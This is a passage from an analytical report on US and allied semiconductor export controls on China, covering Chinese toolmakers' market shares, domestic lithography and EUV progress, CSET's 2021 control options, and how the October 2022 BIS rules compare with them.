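| All deposition | 2% | 7% | United States, 61% |
| Physical vapour deposition | About 1% | 10% | United States, 86% |
| Chemical vapour deposition | About 1% | 7% | United States, 78% |
| Dry etching | About 2% | 11% | United States, 59% |
| Dry stripping (removing photoresist) | About 18% | 35% | China and Japan, 35% each |
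| Lithography | Negligible | Negligible | Netherlands, 79% |

For etching and cleaning tools as a whole, the Chinese share rose from under 3 percent to almost 9 percent. The Chinese share of polishing tools rose by 8 percentage points, nearly all from one company, Hwatsing. Even among i-line lithography tools, the oldest type still in common use, Chinese firms had only 4 percent.

Chinese firms also did worst in the hardest parts of the markets they were entering. Atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time for the most advanced chips, was the kind of deposition where precision mattered most, and the Chinese share stayed below 1 percent. This is close to what Khan expected, since the 2021 brief put China's best prospects outside lithography.

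Some of the gains came from reclassifying a company rather than from Chinese engineering. The largest supplier of dry stripping tools is Mattson Technology, an American company that the Chinese state-backed investor Beijing E-Town bought in 2016. In 2021, Khan and colleagues counted Mattson as American and put the Chinese share of this market at zero. CSET's newer figures count it as Chinese. Mattson also makes rapid thermal processing tools, so its classification affects the list of chokepoints too. Although Mattson is Chinese-owned, the United States can still control what it exports from American soil.

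Market shares lag behind technical progress because a toolmaker books revenue only after it has developed a machine and persuaded a fab to buy it. The data leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use. They also do not show where each tool was sold, so a Chinese firm with 7 percent of the world market may have a much larger share in China.

More recent claims about self-sufficiency can be misread because "localization rate" can mean either the share of a machine's components that come from China or the share of the Chinese market held by Chinese firms. SMEE said in November 2026 that more than 90 percent of the key components in its front-end lithography systems came from China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Yole Group estimates that Chinese firms had under 5 percent of their home market for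 lithography in 2025. Both figures can be true, since a scanner made almost entirely in China can still have few customers.

The machines behind the 90 percent figure are also older types. SMEE showed models of two dry scanners at a Shanghai trade fair, one for KrF light and one for i-line, according to 21世纪经济报道's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026). SMEE says its machines have been running reliably at leading Chinese logic and memory fabs and have helped process more than ten million wafers. If so, the company has advanced considerably since 2021, when Khan and colleagues found fabs using its machines only for packaging. But SMEE concedes that its dry scanners are slower than the best foreign ones and less accurate at aligning one layer with the next, which is known as overlay.

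### The first Chinese immersion scanners

The immersion scanner that SMEE had planned for 2021 or 2022 did not enter production until 2026, and then at another company. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (July 2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned firm. Aishengna had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a Huawei-backed toolmaker. Aishengna planned to make about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

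Reports disagree about how far along the first machines are. Two people told The Information, which broke the story, that they expected deliveries in 2026. Reuters' source said the scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. A day after the Reuters report, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Either way, fabs still had to test whether the scanners could make chips reliably.

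Chinese immersion tools may have trouble with the most advanced chips. At 7 nm, an immersion tool needs extra passes, and each must line up almost perfectly with the one before. Small errors in this alignment, called overlay, can ruin a 7 nm chip even if they would do no harm at 28 nm. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase made a similar point about Aishengna, arguing that a handful of tools does not amount to tools fit for mass production, which depends on yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers.

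China also makes few machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026) compares China's output of five a year with ASML's 130. If Aishengna makes 20 in 2027, that will be about 15 percent of the number ASML makes. If each processes only a third as many wafers as a leading machine, the most Khan expected of SMEE's scanner, the 20 will match the capacity of about seven ASML machines, or 5 percent of ASML's yearly output. No one has published the speed of Aishengna's machine, so the 5 percent figure is only a rough estimate.

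In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not make immersion scanners on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The five machines reported in July still need testing and do not amount to production on that scale. Twenty machines a year in regular use at SMIC would be much stronger evidence against the forecast. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) nevertheless presented the July reports as an embarrassment for the forecast, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7 percent in a day.

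### The EUV prototype

China made progress on EUV sooner than many in Washington had hoped. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that scientists in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It filled nearly an entire factory floor. According to TechSpot's account of the investigation, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made working chips.

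At least three of the five accelerants contributed to the prototype. The team included former ASML engineers, who worked under false names and reverse-engineered elements of ASML's systems. They also took parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The prototype is therefore weak evidence that China can supply everything an EUV scanner needs. A production line would need a steady supply of new mirrors, light sources and other parts, which old machines cannot provide.

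The light source is one of the hardest parts of an EUV scanner to replace. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90 percent of it was Chinese. Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it was still three to five years from mass production. ASML's early production scanners used sources of about 250 watts. The photoresist needs a certain dose of light, so with everything else equal, a 15-watt source takes about 17 times as long to expose each wafer. A fab could use a scanner with that source for research, but not to make chips in large numbers.

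Three to five years from October 2026 is late 2029 to late 2031, and that estimate covers only one component. The Shenzhen machine has its own light source and may progress faster, but a Reuters report in July 2026 still described it as years from production. Jo (2026) came to a similar view in October in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

Chinese industry has been planning around the delay. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged in October 2026 that China still relied on deep ultraviolet lithography while its engineers worked on EUV. *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026) describes the company's alternative of shortening the wires inside its chips by breaking with the usual flat layout. Shorter wires carry signals faster, so a designer can gain some speed without a newer node.

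Khan's estimate of at least a decade could therefore still be right. China had a prototype after four years, but Khan had warned that most of the difficulty comes after the prototype. The estimate would be wrong if a Chinese fab started mass production with Chinese-made EUV tools before 2031. The further suggestion that China might never succeed looks less likely than it did in 2021.

### Do the controls speed China up?

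A country that cannot buy a tool has a strong reason to build it. IO+ (2025), a Dutch technology news site, argued after the December report that the blockade had spurred China's EUV project, the opposite of what Western governments had wanted. In an earlier case, the United States put China's national supercomputing centres on the Entity List to stop them buying Intel chips, and the centres bought Chinese-designed processors instead.

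The objection is strongest on the fifth accelerant, cooperation with fabs. A fab that can buy a proven tool from Applied Materials has little reason to risk its output on an untested Chinese one. Once it can no longer buy the American tool, it has to help a Chinese supplier improve, which gives the supplier revenue and years of testing it could not get before. CSET accepted much of this in 2025, concluding that the controls had accelerated China's push for its own tools and had almost certainly raised demand for them.

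The timing is consistent with Chinese fabs replacing foreign tools with domestic ones in response to export controls. China's share of the polishing market jumped from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, just after the American rules of October 2022. Piotech, a maker of deposition tools, gained nearly all of its share of the chemical vapour deposition market in the last two years of the data. But Chinese toolmakers sell mostly to Chinese fabs, so their share of the world market would also have risen if those fabs were buying more equipment of every kind, even without any switch from foreign tools. CSET's data do not record where the tools were sold, so they cannot be used to separate the two effects.

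Defenders of the controls reply that China had decided on self-sufficiency long before. In 2015 it launched Made in China 2025, its plan to build up advanced industries. SMEE, founded in 2002, had announced its immersion scanner before the October 2022 rules. By early 2021 China was giving its chip industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies, and Chinese research institutes were trying to develop EUV components. On this view, China would have replaced foreign tools as soon as it could, whatever US policy was.

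This shows that the controls did not create the ambition, but they may still have affected the effort. Toolmakers and materials firms had received only 8 percent of the early money. Khan noted in January 2021 that China was not making a comprehensive effort to build its own tools for 16 nm and below. The state chip fund moved heavily into toolmakers in its second phase, which began in 2019, after Washington had started restricting Huawei but three years before the broad controls. Chinese analysts expect equipment, especially lithography, to remain a priority in the third phase, which has more than $47 billion to invest.

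Aishengna's history fits both accounts. Its owners set it up in August 2023, ten months after the American rules, with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), but it drew on teams that had worked on lithography for years. The controls may well have brought more money and urgency to an effort that already existed.

The controls may have been worth having even if they sped up China's toolmaking. Without them, Chinese fabs would have had the foreign machines in the meantime, and Chinese toolmakers could have taken more of them apart. The Shenzhen prototype used old ASML parts, which shows that exports can speed up copying too. A control's value depends on how long China needs to replace the tool. The EUV control has kept those machines out of Chinese fabs since 2019, and a domestic replacement is still years away. For ordinary etching or polishing tools, where Chinese firms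 were close behind, a control gains little time and gives those firms the customers they lacked. Khan's rule was to control a tool only if China could not make it.

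## CSET's 2021 plan for export controls

Khan's rule about tools is part of a longer procedure, which CSET published in January 2021 as *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. The procedure has three goals. The United States and its allies first try to slow China's building of advanced fabs. If that doesn't work, they try to slow its progress in chip design. If either effort succeeds, China still depends on imported chips, and the exporting countries can pursue the third goal, which is to control who in China gets them. If both fail, China can design and make advanced chips itself, and the exporters lose their leverage.

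CSET also wanted more fabs in the United States, whose share of world capacity had fallen to 10 percent. It assumed that world demand for chips would be about the same wherever the fabs were, so other countries would build the fabs that China could not.

| Option | What the exporters control | Main countries that have to act | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Lithography tools | Netherlands, Japan | From the start |
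| 1B | Other chipmaking tools | United States, Japan | If the Netherlands refuses to join |
| 1C | Both kinds of tools | All of these | If every supplier joins |
| 2 | Photomasks, photoresists and mask-making tools | United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany, Sweden | Alongside option 1 |
| 3 | EDA software that supports Chinese fabs | United States | Alongside option 1 |
| 4 | EDA software and design blocks for Chinese chip designers | United States, United Kingdom | If controls on fabs fail |
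| 5 | Foreign fabs' process data for Chinese EDA firms | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | If controls on fabs fail |
| 6 | Finished chips | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | Once China depends on imports |
| 7 | Foreign designs that Chinese fabs could manufacture | United States, United Kingdom | If China has the fabs but cannot design |
| 8 | Large purchases of cloud computing | Countries with large cloud providers | Alongside option 6 |

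### Tools and materials

The choice within option 1 depends mostly on the Netherlands. Controlling lithography alone is simple, but the Dutch government might refuse to extend its EUV ban to immersion scanners. CSET saw a way to restrict EUV scanners without Dutch cooperation. The scanners contain light sources from an American subsidiary of ASML and mirrors and lasers from two German firms. The United States could use its de minimis rule, which extends US controls to foreign goods containing more than a set share of controlled American parts.

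A control on immersion scanners also needed new wording. The US list covered scanners that could print features of 45 nm or less. The regulation calculates the smallest feature as 0.35 × λ / NA, as Khan pointed out in the October 2020 survey of export controls. For the best immersion scanners, that is 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or 50 nm. The control therefore did not apply to these scanners, although TSMC had used them to make 7 nm chips.

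If the Dutch refuse, the next step is option 1B, in which the United States and Japan withhold other tools. Many of these tools work at several nodes, so officials would have to approve a tool for an older fab and refuse the same tool for an advanced one. An older fab could in theory pass its machines on to an advanced one. CSET thought this risk was low, because the machines fill rooms and break easily, and their makers usually help install them. As a safeguard, officials could refuse licences to any company that also owned an advanced fab.

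Option 1C combines the two. The United States would lose some of its own sales, which might persuade the Dutch and Japanese to give up theirs. The option also protects against a concentrated Chinese effort. If the allies withheld only lithography tools, China could spend billions of dollars a year developing its own and import everything else.

Fabs use up the photoresists covered by option 2 and must keep buying more, so a ban would hurt existing fabs as well as new ones. Japan demonstrated this in July 2019, when it restricted exports of photoresists and other chemicals to South Korea and put Samsung's fabs in jeopardy. South Korean firms responded by developing substitutes and looking for other suppliers, so such a control may work quickly but lose its effect soon after.

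Option 3 uses the American lead in EDA software. Each fab gives software firms a process design kit, a set of data describing what its manufacturing process can do. The firms then adapt their programs to that process, and without that work nobody can design chips for the fab. But the data travel from China to the United States, so there may be no American export to control. CSET suggested that the US government might need to use some other law.

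### Design as the fallback

Options 4 and 5 are fallbacks, for use only if controls on fabs prove politically impossible or fail. Option 4 would withhold EDA software and licensed design blocks from Chinese designers. This would cost American and British firms revenue, and designers can pirate software that runs on their own computers, so CSET wanted to limit the option to the newest nodes and to sensitive products such as chips for training AI. Under option 5, Intel, TSMC and Samsung would keep their most advanced process design kits from Chinese EDA firms. This would cost less, since those firms were too small to matter much as partners.

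### Finished chips

The third goal makes sense only if China still needs foreign chips. Under option 6A, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, home to every company that could then make chips at 10 nm or below, would control their own exports. CSET warned in a separate summary that Taiwan might be reluctant to take part. Option 6B would get around a refusal by using the foreign direct product rule, which had already led TSMC to stop supplying Huawei. CSET preferred agreement among the chipmaking countries and wanted to reserve the rule for major security risks or as a bargaining tool.

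Option 6C would change the de minimis rule, under which American designs did not count once they were part of a physical chip. For example, when the American company AMD sent processor designs to Taiwan, US controls did not apply to the finished processors shipped to China, no matter how much of their value came from the design.

China might also build advanced fabs but remain weak in design. Its fabs could then manufacture foreign designs, and controls on imported chips would not cover the resulting chips. Option 7 would address this by restricting those designs. Option 8 would require cloud companies to check who was buying large amounts of computing and why, since a customer can rent a chip without importing it. US controls still did not cover cloud services in May 2023, according to CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023).

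### Choosing the node

If the threshold for controls on tools is set at an older node, the controls deny China more tools, but toolmakers lose more sales and China can undermine the controls sooner. The table gives CSET's figures. The last column is its estimate of the total gross margin (revenue minus the cost of making the goods) that toolmakers would lose.

| Threshold | Forecast Chinese spending on affected tools, 2021 | China's existing fabs in that range | How effective the control would be | Lost gross margin |
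|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | $9.6 billion | Significant capacity | Moderately, in the near term | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nm | $7.5 billion | A small amount | Highly, at least in the near term | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm | $1.1 billion | Minimal | Highly, in the medium or long term | $920 million |
| 5 nm | None | None | Highly, in the long term, but perhaps with little effect on China | Minimal |

Khan and Flynn had proposed a 45 nm threshold in April 2020. They calculated that Chinese companies' share of world fab capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent when weighted by the number of transistors produced. They assumed that China's imported tools would eventually wear out because foreign firms could no longer repair them.

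By January 2021, CSET considered a threshold of 28 nm or 16 nm easier to sustain. China already had many fabs at 45 nm and below, and was developing its own tools for 28 nm. Moving the threshold from 28 to 16 nm would cut toolmakers' lost sales by about 85 percent, and China's computing would still cost five times as much as it would on 5 nm chips. On these figures, 16 nm looks like the best tradeoff. A 5 nm threshold would cost toolmakers almost nothing, but China could still make 7 nm chips, so CSET kept it as a last resort.

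The 16 nm threshold is weak because it applies to fabs, while the most important machine, the immersion scanner, can make chips on either side of it. Chinese fabs would need these scanners for 28 nm chips, and the same scanners can print 7 nm chips in several passes. CSET relied on licensing officers and the difficulty of moving machines to keep the two uses separate. In June 2026, *The Lithography Loophole*, published by the Washington think tank AEI, argued that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines would almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end chips that year.

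### Strict licences

CSET attached several conditions to the plan, and the first was a presumption of denial whenever the buyer was a Chinese fab. The reason was that officials approved most applications for items on the control list, as Khan's survey found from licensing data that BIS had released after a freedom-of-information request. In 2018, exporters filed only seven applications to send chipmaking tools to China, and officials approved all of them. The controls were failing because few tools still needed a licence and officials granted licences for those that did. Few exports outside the chip industry needed a licence either, and the Congressional Research Service (2021) calculated that only 0.5 percent of US exports to China in 2019 required one from BIS.

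Officials were much stricter about exports to companies on the Entity List and to military buyers, and typically denied those applications. But a presumption of denial can have large gaps. When the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, the presumption covered only tools "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. CSET noted that fabs typically use the same tools at 14 nm, so nearly all of them fell under the more lenient case-by-case review. Huawei also faced a presumption of denial, yet BIS approved 113 licences for it between November 2020 and April 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. For this reason, CSET wanted Congress to oversee licensing decisions.

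CSET also cited the Soviet Union as a warning about weak enforcement. The CIA estimated in 1986 that the Soviet Union had spent $2 billion on more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, enough for 24 fabs. The agency thought the Soviet lag of eight to nine years would have grown by another decade without Western technology.

### Joint action

The second condition was that all the supplying countries act together. The Wassenaar Arrangement was too slow for this and included Russia, so CSET proposed a smaller forum of the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. It opposed broad unilateral US controls because even lenient licensing could drive Chinese customers who feared delays to other suppliers. CNAS (2020) had given similar advice a month earlier, arguing that the United States could rarely be fully effective on its own. The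 United States, the Netherlands and Japan later worked outside the existing multilateral bodies to align their controls on tools, which an interview in War on the Rocks describes as a political success.

The case of Fujian Jinhua suggests that the United States can sometimes succeed by acting alone. In 2018 it put the Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List just as the company was equipping a new $6 billion plant. Staff from Applied Materials left the same day, and engineers from KLA-Tencor, Lam Research and ASML soon followed. Khan suggested that ASML may have gone along because its scanners were of little use without American tools. Executives at Japanese toolmakers said they would not sell to blacklisted firms either, partly to avoid angering Washington. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019. But this was one company accused of stealing trade secrets, and foreign toolmakers would have had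 far more to lose from stopping sales to every advanced fab in China.

### Foreign fabs and compensation

Foreign companies owned more than 40 percent of the chip capacity in China, including a TSMC plant at 16 nm and an SK Hynix memory plant at 18 nm. CSET suggested that governments could exempt these fabs if their owners obeyed the controls on finished chips, but should refuse tools for newly planned ones. Khan and Flynn had considered a stricter version that also ruled out upgrades. They estimated that exempting the foreign fabs would leave plants in China with 3.3 percent of world capacity, weighted by transistors, compared with 0.2 percent for the Chinese-owned plants alone. The exemption would therefore preserve most of the advanced production in China, but under foreign control.

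To win over toolmakers and their governments, CSET proposed public research funding equal to each firm's lost gross margin. A firm that loses a sale also avoids the cost of making the machine, so this sum should leave it about as well off as before. CSET started from a forecast of $13.2 billion in Chinese spending on fab equipment in 2021. Firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 94 percent of the market and had gross margins of 45 percent. If the controls covered every Chinese fab, these firms stood to lose about $5.6 billion in gross margin a year.

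CSET estimated that the losses would last two years. New fabs elsewhere would take three years to build, but order backlogs, advance notice of the controls and early deliveries to the new fabs would spare toolmakers about a year of lost sales. The last column of the table scales the $11.2 billion total by the share of spending above the threshold. The calculation depends on the prediction that sales would recover once fabs moved.

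### Chips for civilian buyers

CSET wanted exporters to refuse AI chip sales in China to the state, supercomputing centres, human-rights abusers and companies working with the military, but to sell freely there for peaceful commercial uses.

CSET reasoned that a ban on chip sales to China would needlessly damage the country's civilian economy and cost American chipmakers much of their revenue. A ban on chipmaking tools would do less lasting damage to toolmakers, because they could sell the same machines to fabs elsewhere, while chipmakers could not replace their lost Chinese customers. Denying chips to the Chinese military alone would cost chipmakers little. The US Defense Department uses less than 1 percent of the world's chips, and CSET thought the Chinese military unlikely to use much more.

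CSET also compared the "hundreds of billions of dollars a year" that private Chinese buyers spent on American and allied chips with the $15 billion a year that Beijing gave its own chip industry. Most of the buyers' money would support foreign chipmakers as long as they could import chips. If they could not, some of it would go to Chinese firms and might help them more than any subsidy.

The first figure is probably too high. A footnote in the same brief gives China's 2018 chip imports as $312.7 billion, but this includes chips that factories in China built into phones and computers for export. Another estimate in the footnote excludes those chips and is less than $100 billion. Even $100 billion would be more than six times the subsidies, so the argument still holds, but by a smaller margin.

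Khan and Flynn also warned that restricting chip exports might be unwise until controls on tools had limited what Chinese fabs could make. Otherwise, Chinese buyers would turn to domestic fabs equipped with imported machines.

### Tracking AI chips

For AI chips, CSET also proposed going beyond ordinary export controls by requiring sellers to report who bought advanced chips in countries of concern, which types they bought and how many. The requirement would also cover resales within those countries. The allies could then cut off developers who used AI for military purposes, or who built it so unsafely or unethically that competitors might lower their own safety standards to keep up.

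CSET suggested covering only server-grade chips made with the three-dimensional transistors that most manufacturers adopted at 16 or 14 nm. Phone chips are too weak to train advanced systems, and general-purpose processors are too inefficient. CSET also distinguished chips that train AI systems from chips that only run them. A buyer who can download a trained system needs only chips that can run it. But governments rarely publish sensitive systems, so a country that wants one has to train its own.

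For example, CSET imagined a foreign government setting up a large AI project to find security flaws in other countries' computers. The allies could deny it the chips and use the delay to improve their own defences.

The foreign direct product rule would be the simplest way to enforce these controls. Controls on American chip designs would be weaker, because a Chinese company could send its own design to TSMC. CSET did not say how officials would recognise unsafe development, or who would judge it. The reporting rule also covered only countries of concern, so it would not have applied to American laboratories, which could start the same kind of race.

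### Military use of civilian technology

The plan works only if exporters can tell civilian buyers from military ones. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published in June 2022, examined how the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), obtained AI chips. It found 97 public records of purchases, and American companies had designed nearly all of the chips, according to Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* (2022). The PLA bought the chips through intermediaries. It also bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that could legally import the chips. CSET's summary concluded that controls on particular buyers were probably not enough to keep AI chips from the PLA.

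*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick in April 2026, draws more recent evidence from thousands of PLA procurement documents. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which US rules barred it from buying. Another unit sought a supplier of computing time on Nvidia GPUs. Other units asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, including one to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

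The request for H100s is an enforcement problem, and better tracking might help. The DeepSeek requests are harder to deal with. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, and a check on the buyer would have found a commercial laboratory doing commercial work, since the military use came later. CSET's plan did allow exporters to refuse companies that collaborated with the PLA, but a broad reading of that category would cover much of China's AI industry. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a paper from the think tank American Compass, goes further, arguing that the distinction between civilian and military buyers is effectively meaningless and that the United States should sell China no advanced AI chips at all.

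The procurement documents support a narrower conclusion because they record only what PLA units asked for. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses, and many of the documents require domestic technology. Sixteen H100s are also very few compared with the many thousands that developers use to train a leading system. Exporters may therefore be able to keep very large clusters out of military hands, which would hinder uses such as nuclear weapons design. But if they sell chips to civilian laboratories, they cannot expect to keep the results from the PLA.

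### China's reasons to build its own chips

Selling chips to China weakens the commercial case for Chinese fabs. A Chinese cloud company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to accept a slower domestic chip, and the domestic chipmaker loses the revenue it needs to improve. A ban on chips alone would strengthen the case for those fabs. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* accepts that such a ban would strengthen Chinese chip design in the long run and argues that it makes sense only with further controls.

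The supercomputing centres that lost access to Intel's chips had already shown how this could happen. They used Chinese-designed replacements to build TaihuLight, the world's most powerful supercomputer from 2016 to 2018. Khan could not establish whether TSMC or a Chinese fab had made the processors. This matters for CSET's plan because controls on tools could have prevented production only if the fab was Chinese.

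CSET wanted to keep China dependent so that other countries could influence what it did with chips. But the Chinese government could avoid that influence only by building its own industry, so it had a reason to do so even at a loss. Fear of being cut off can also change how companies behave. Huawei stockpiled American components for a year before the 2019 ban. Between 2018 and 2019, the share of its phones with chips from the American firm Qualcomm fell from 24 to 8.6 percent, while the share with chips from Taiwan's MediaTek more than doubled.

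CSET's plan would therefore have reduced Chinese companies' interest in domestic chips while giving the government more reason to pay for them. CSET expected Beijing to respond with larger subsidies, more recruitment of foreign engineers and more hacking. It suggested that the allies offer to drop the stricter controls, perhaps keeping only those on lithography at 16 nm and below, if China ended its chip subsidies. In return, Beijing would have had to stop funding the fabs that could free it from the remaining controls.

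## How the October 2022 rules compare with CSET's proposals

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which adopted much of CSET's plan for chipmaking tools but restricted finished chips far more tightly than CSET had advised. The rules on tools took effect that day, those on work by Americans for Chinese fabs on 12 October, and those on AI chips and supercomputers on 21 October. BIS considered the matter too urgent to seek public comment first. It argued that China was using AI and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

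### Which chips need a licence

BIS added an entry to the Commerce Control List, numbered 3A090, that covers a chip if it meets two conditions:

- It can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting its memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with, comes to at least 4,800.

A chip can typically do twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length therefore gives about the same result whichever speed the manufacturer advertises.

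Nvidia's A100, for example, does 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. With 8-bit numbers it does 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. BIS doesn't count the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros. The A100's links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes a second, so it meets the link-speed threshold exactly and exceeds the performance threshold by 4 percent, which suggests that officials chose the thresholds to catch it. The older V100 scores only 125 × 16 = 2,000 and has links of 300 gigabytes a second, so the entry doesn't cover it.

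The condition on links limits the entry to chips suited to large clusters. A graphics card for games may calculate as fast as an A100, but it exchanges data with other chips far more slowly. The condition also let manufacturers avoid the entry's licence requirement by selling a chip as fast as the A100 with slower links, and Nvidia soon sold one in China, the A800. The entry does cover any chip that a user could program to reach the threshold, so a manufacturer can't escape it with a software setting that the buyer can reverse.

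The licence requirement applies to every buyer in China, with a presumption of denial. BIS expected the rules as a whole to bring in about 1,700 extra applications a year, 1,600 of them because of the controls on chips and the computers containing them.

### Supercomputers and foreign-made chips

A buyer could still have linked thousands of weaker chips, so BIS also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100,000 trillion calculations a second with 64-bit numbers, or twice that with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume is about 600 square metres of floor with racks two metres high. Exporters need a licence for a much wider range of chips if they know the chips will go into such a machine. The V100 does 7.8 trillion 64-bit calculations a second, so about 12,800 of them in that space would meet the definition.

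TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so BIS used the foreign direct product rule in three ways. The first covers chips above the 3A090 threshold bound for China, and the second covers supplies for Chinese supercomputers. The third covers a broad range of foreign-made goods whenever any of 28 Chinese organisations takes part in the deal. All 28 were already on the Entity List, and they include seven national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology, and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

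If a Chinese company uses American EDA software to design a chip above the threshold, the rules also require it to get a US licence before sending the production files to a foreign foundry. CSET had pointed out that controls on American chip designs would leave this route open.

### Fabs, toolmakers and American staff

For chipmaking tools, BIS listed eleven kinds of deposition equipment that need a licence for any buyer in China. Most of them lay down the thin films of cobalt, tungsten and other metals that connect the transistors in advanced chips. A much broader control depends on the destination. Exporters need a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, including software and spare parts, if they know that it will help develop or make chips at a Chinese facility that produces any of the following:

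- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors
- NAND memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, with 128 or more layers
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nm or below

An exporter that doesn't know what a facility makes still needs a licence to send it chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technical data, so suppliers gain little by not asking.

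Exporters also need a licence for anything they know will help a company in China develop or make chipmaking tools or their components. The rule covers many older kinds of tool as well as the most advanced.

The controls on "U.S. persons", a term that includes American citizens and companies, go furthest. U.S. persons need a licence to ship or service equipment for an advanced Chinese fab, or to help ship it, even if the equipment falls outside US export controls. An American engineer at ASML or Tokyo Electron could need a licence for repairs that a Dutch or Japanese colleague could do without one.

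The legal basis is a law against helping foreign weapons programmes, which normally applies only when people know their work contributes to weapons. BIS argued that this was hard to know in China because of military-civil fusion, the country's policy of merging civilian and military industry. It therefore gave notice that support for advanced fabs could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction.

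### Where the rules follow CSET and where they depart

The table sets the rules beside the main proposals in CSET's research.

| Issue | CSET's proposals | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for logic fabs | 28 or 16 nm (45 nm in an earlier paper) | 16/14 nm |
| Licences for Chinese fabs | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Fabs in China with allied owners | Exempt existing fabs, refuse new ones | Case-by-case review |
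| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Restrict them together with allies | Licence for any item under US jurisdiction |
| Foreign engineers working in the United States | Keep restrictions narrow | Exempt from the new list-based controls |
| Lithography | First priority | No scanners among the newly listed tools |
| Foreign direct product rule | For major risks, or as a bargaining tool | Three new versions |
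| AI chips for civilian buyers | Allow sales | Presumption of denial |
| Allies | Agree with them first | Act alone |
| Cloud computing | Vet large purchases | No controls |

The 16 nm threshold is weaker evidence of CSET's influence than it appears. CSET compared four thresholds without settling on 16 nm. Most manufacturers switched to three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nm, so engineers who didn't know the research might well have chosen the same threshold. CSET's comparison had no counterpart to the rules' thresholds for memory chips.

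Two smaller provisions are closer to CSET's proposals. CSET had proposed easier treatment for fabs in China with American or allied owners, and BIS promised to review their applications case by case. CSET also wanted strict controls on technical data but few obstacles for foreign employees. US law treats the release of controlled technical data to a foreign employee as an export, called a deemed export, and BIS exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirements for listed chips and tools.

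CSET had suggested refusing licences to any company that owned an advanced fab. BIS was more lenient here and applied its fab controls to particular facilities, so a Chinese company with an advanced fab could still buy many American tools for its older ones.

The new list omits lithography mainly because no American company sells the scanners. BIS in effect chose option 1B of CSET's plan, which was to control other tools, but acted without Japan. The Netherlands and Japan announced their own controls in 2023.

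BIS described the new controls as unilateral in the rule's text and promised to replace them if an international export control regime adopted its own. CSET had advised that either all the producing countries should apply a control or none should. Departing from that advice was risky for chipmaking tools, because Japanese and Dutch firms could take the sales that American firms lost. The risk was smaller for AI chips, because American firms designed nearly all the leading ones. CSET had also called the foreign direct product rule the simplest and most powerful way to control these chips.

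The United States acting alone may also have suited some allies. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that some governments were happier for Washington to use the foreign direct product rule because they could then blame the United States for lost sales. CSET had seen the rule mainly as something imposed on allies.

### *Silicon Twist* and the limits of end-user lists

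The controls on AI chips are harder to reconcile with CSET's plan, which would have let civilian buyers import them freely. But CSET had also published evidence that screening buyers did not work. In *Silicon Twist*, Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu examined purchase records that the PLA and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. Zafar, in *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, gives the steps by which they narrowed the records down:

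1. Of 66,321 tenders, 21,088 were for equipment.
2. A search for words such as "processor" and "GPU" reduced these to 323 contracts.
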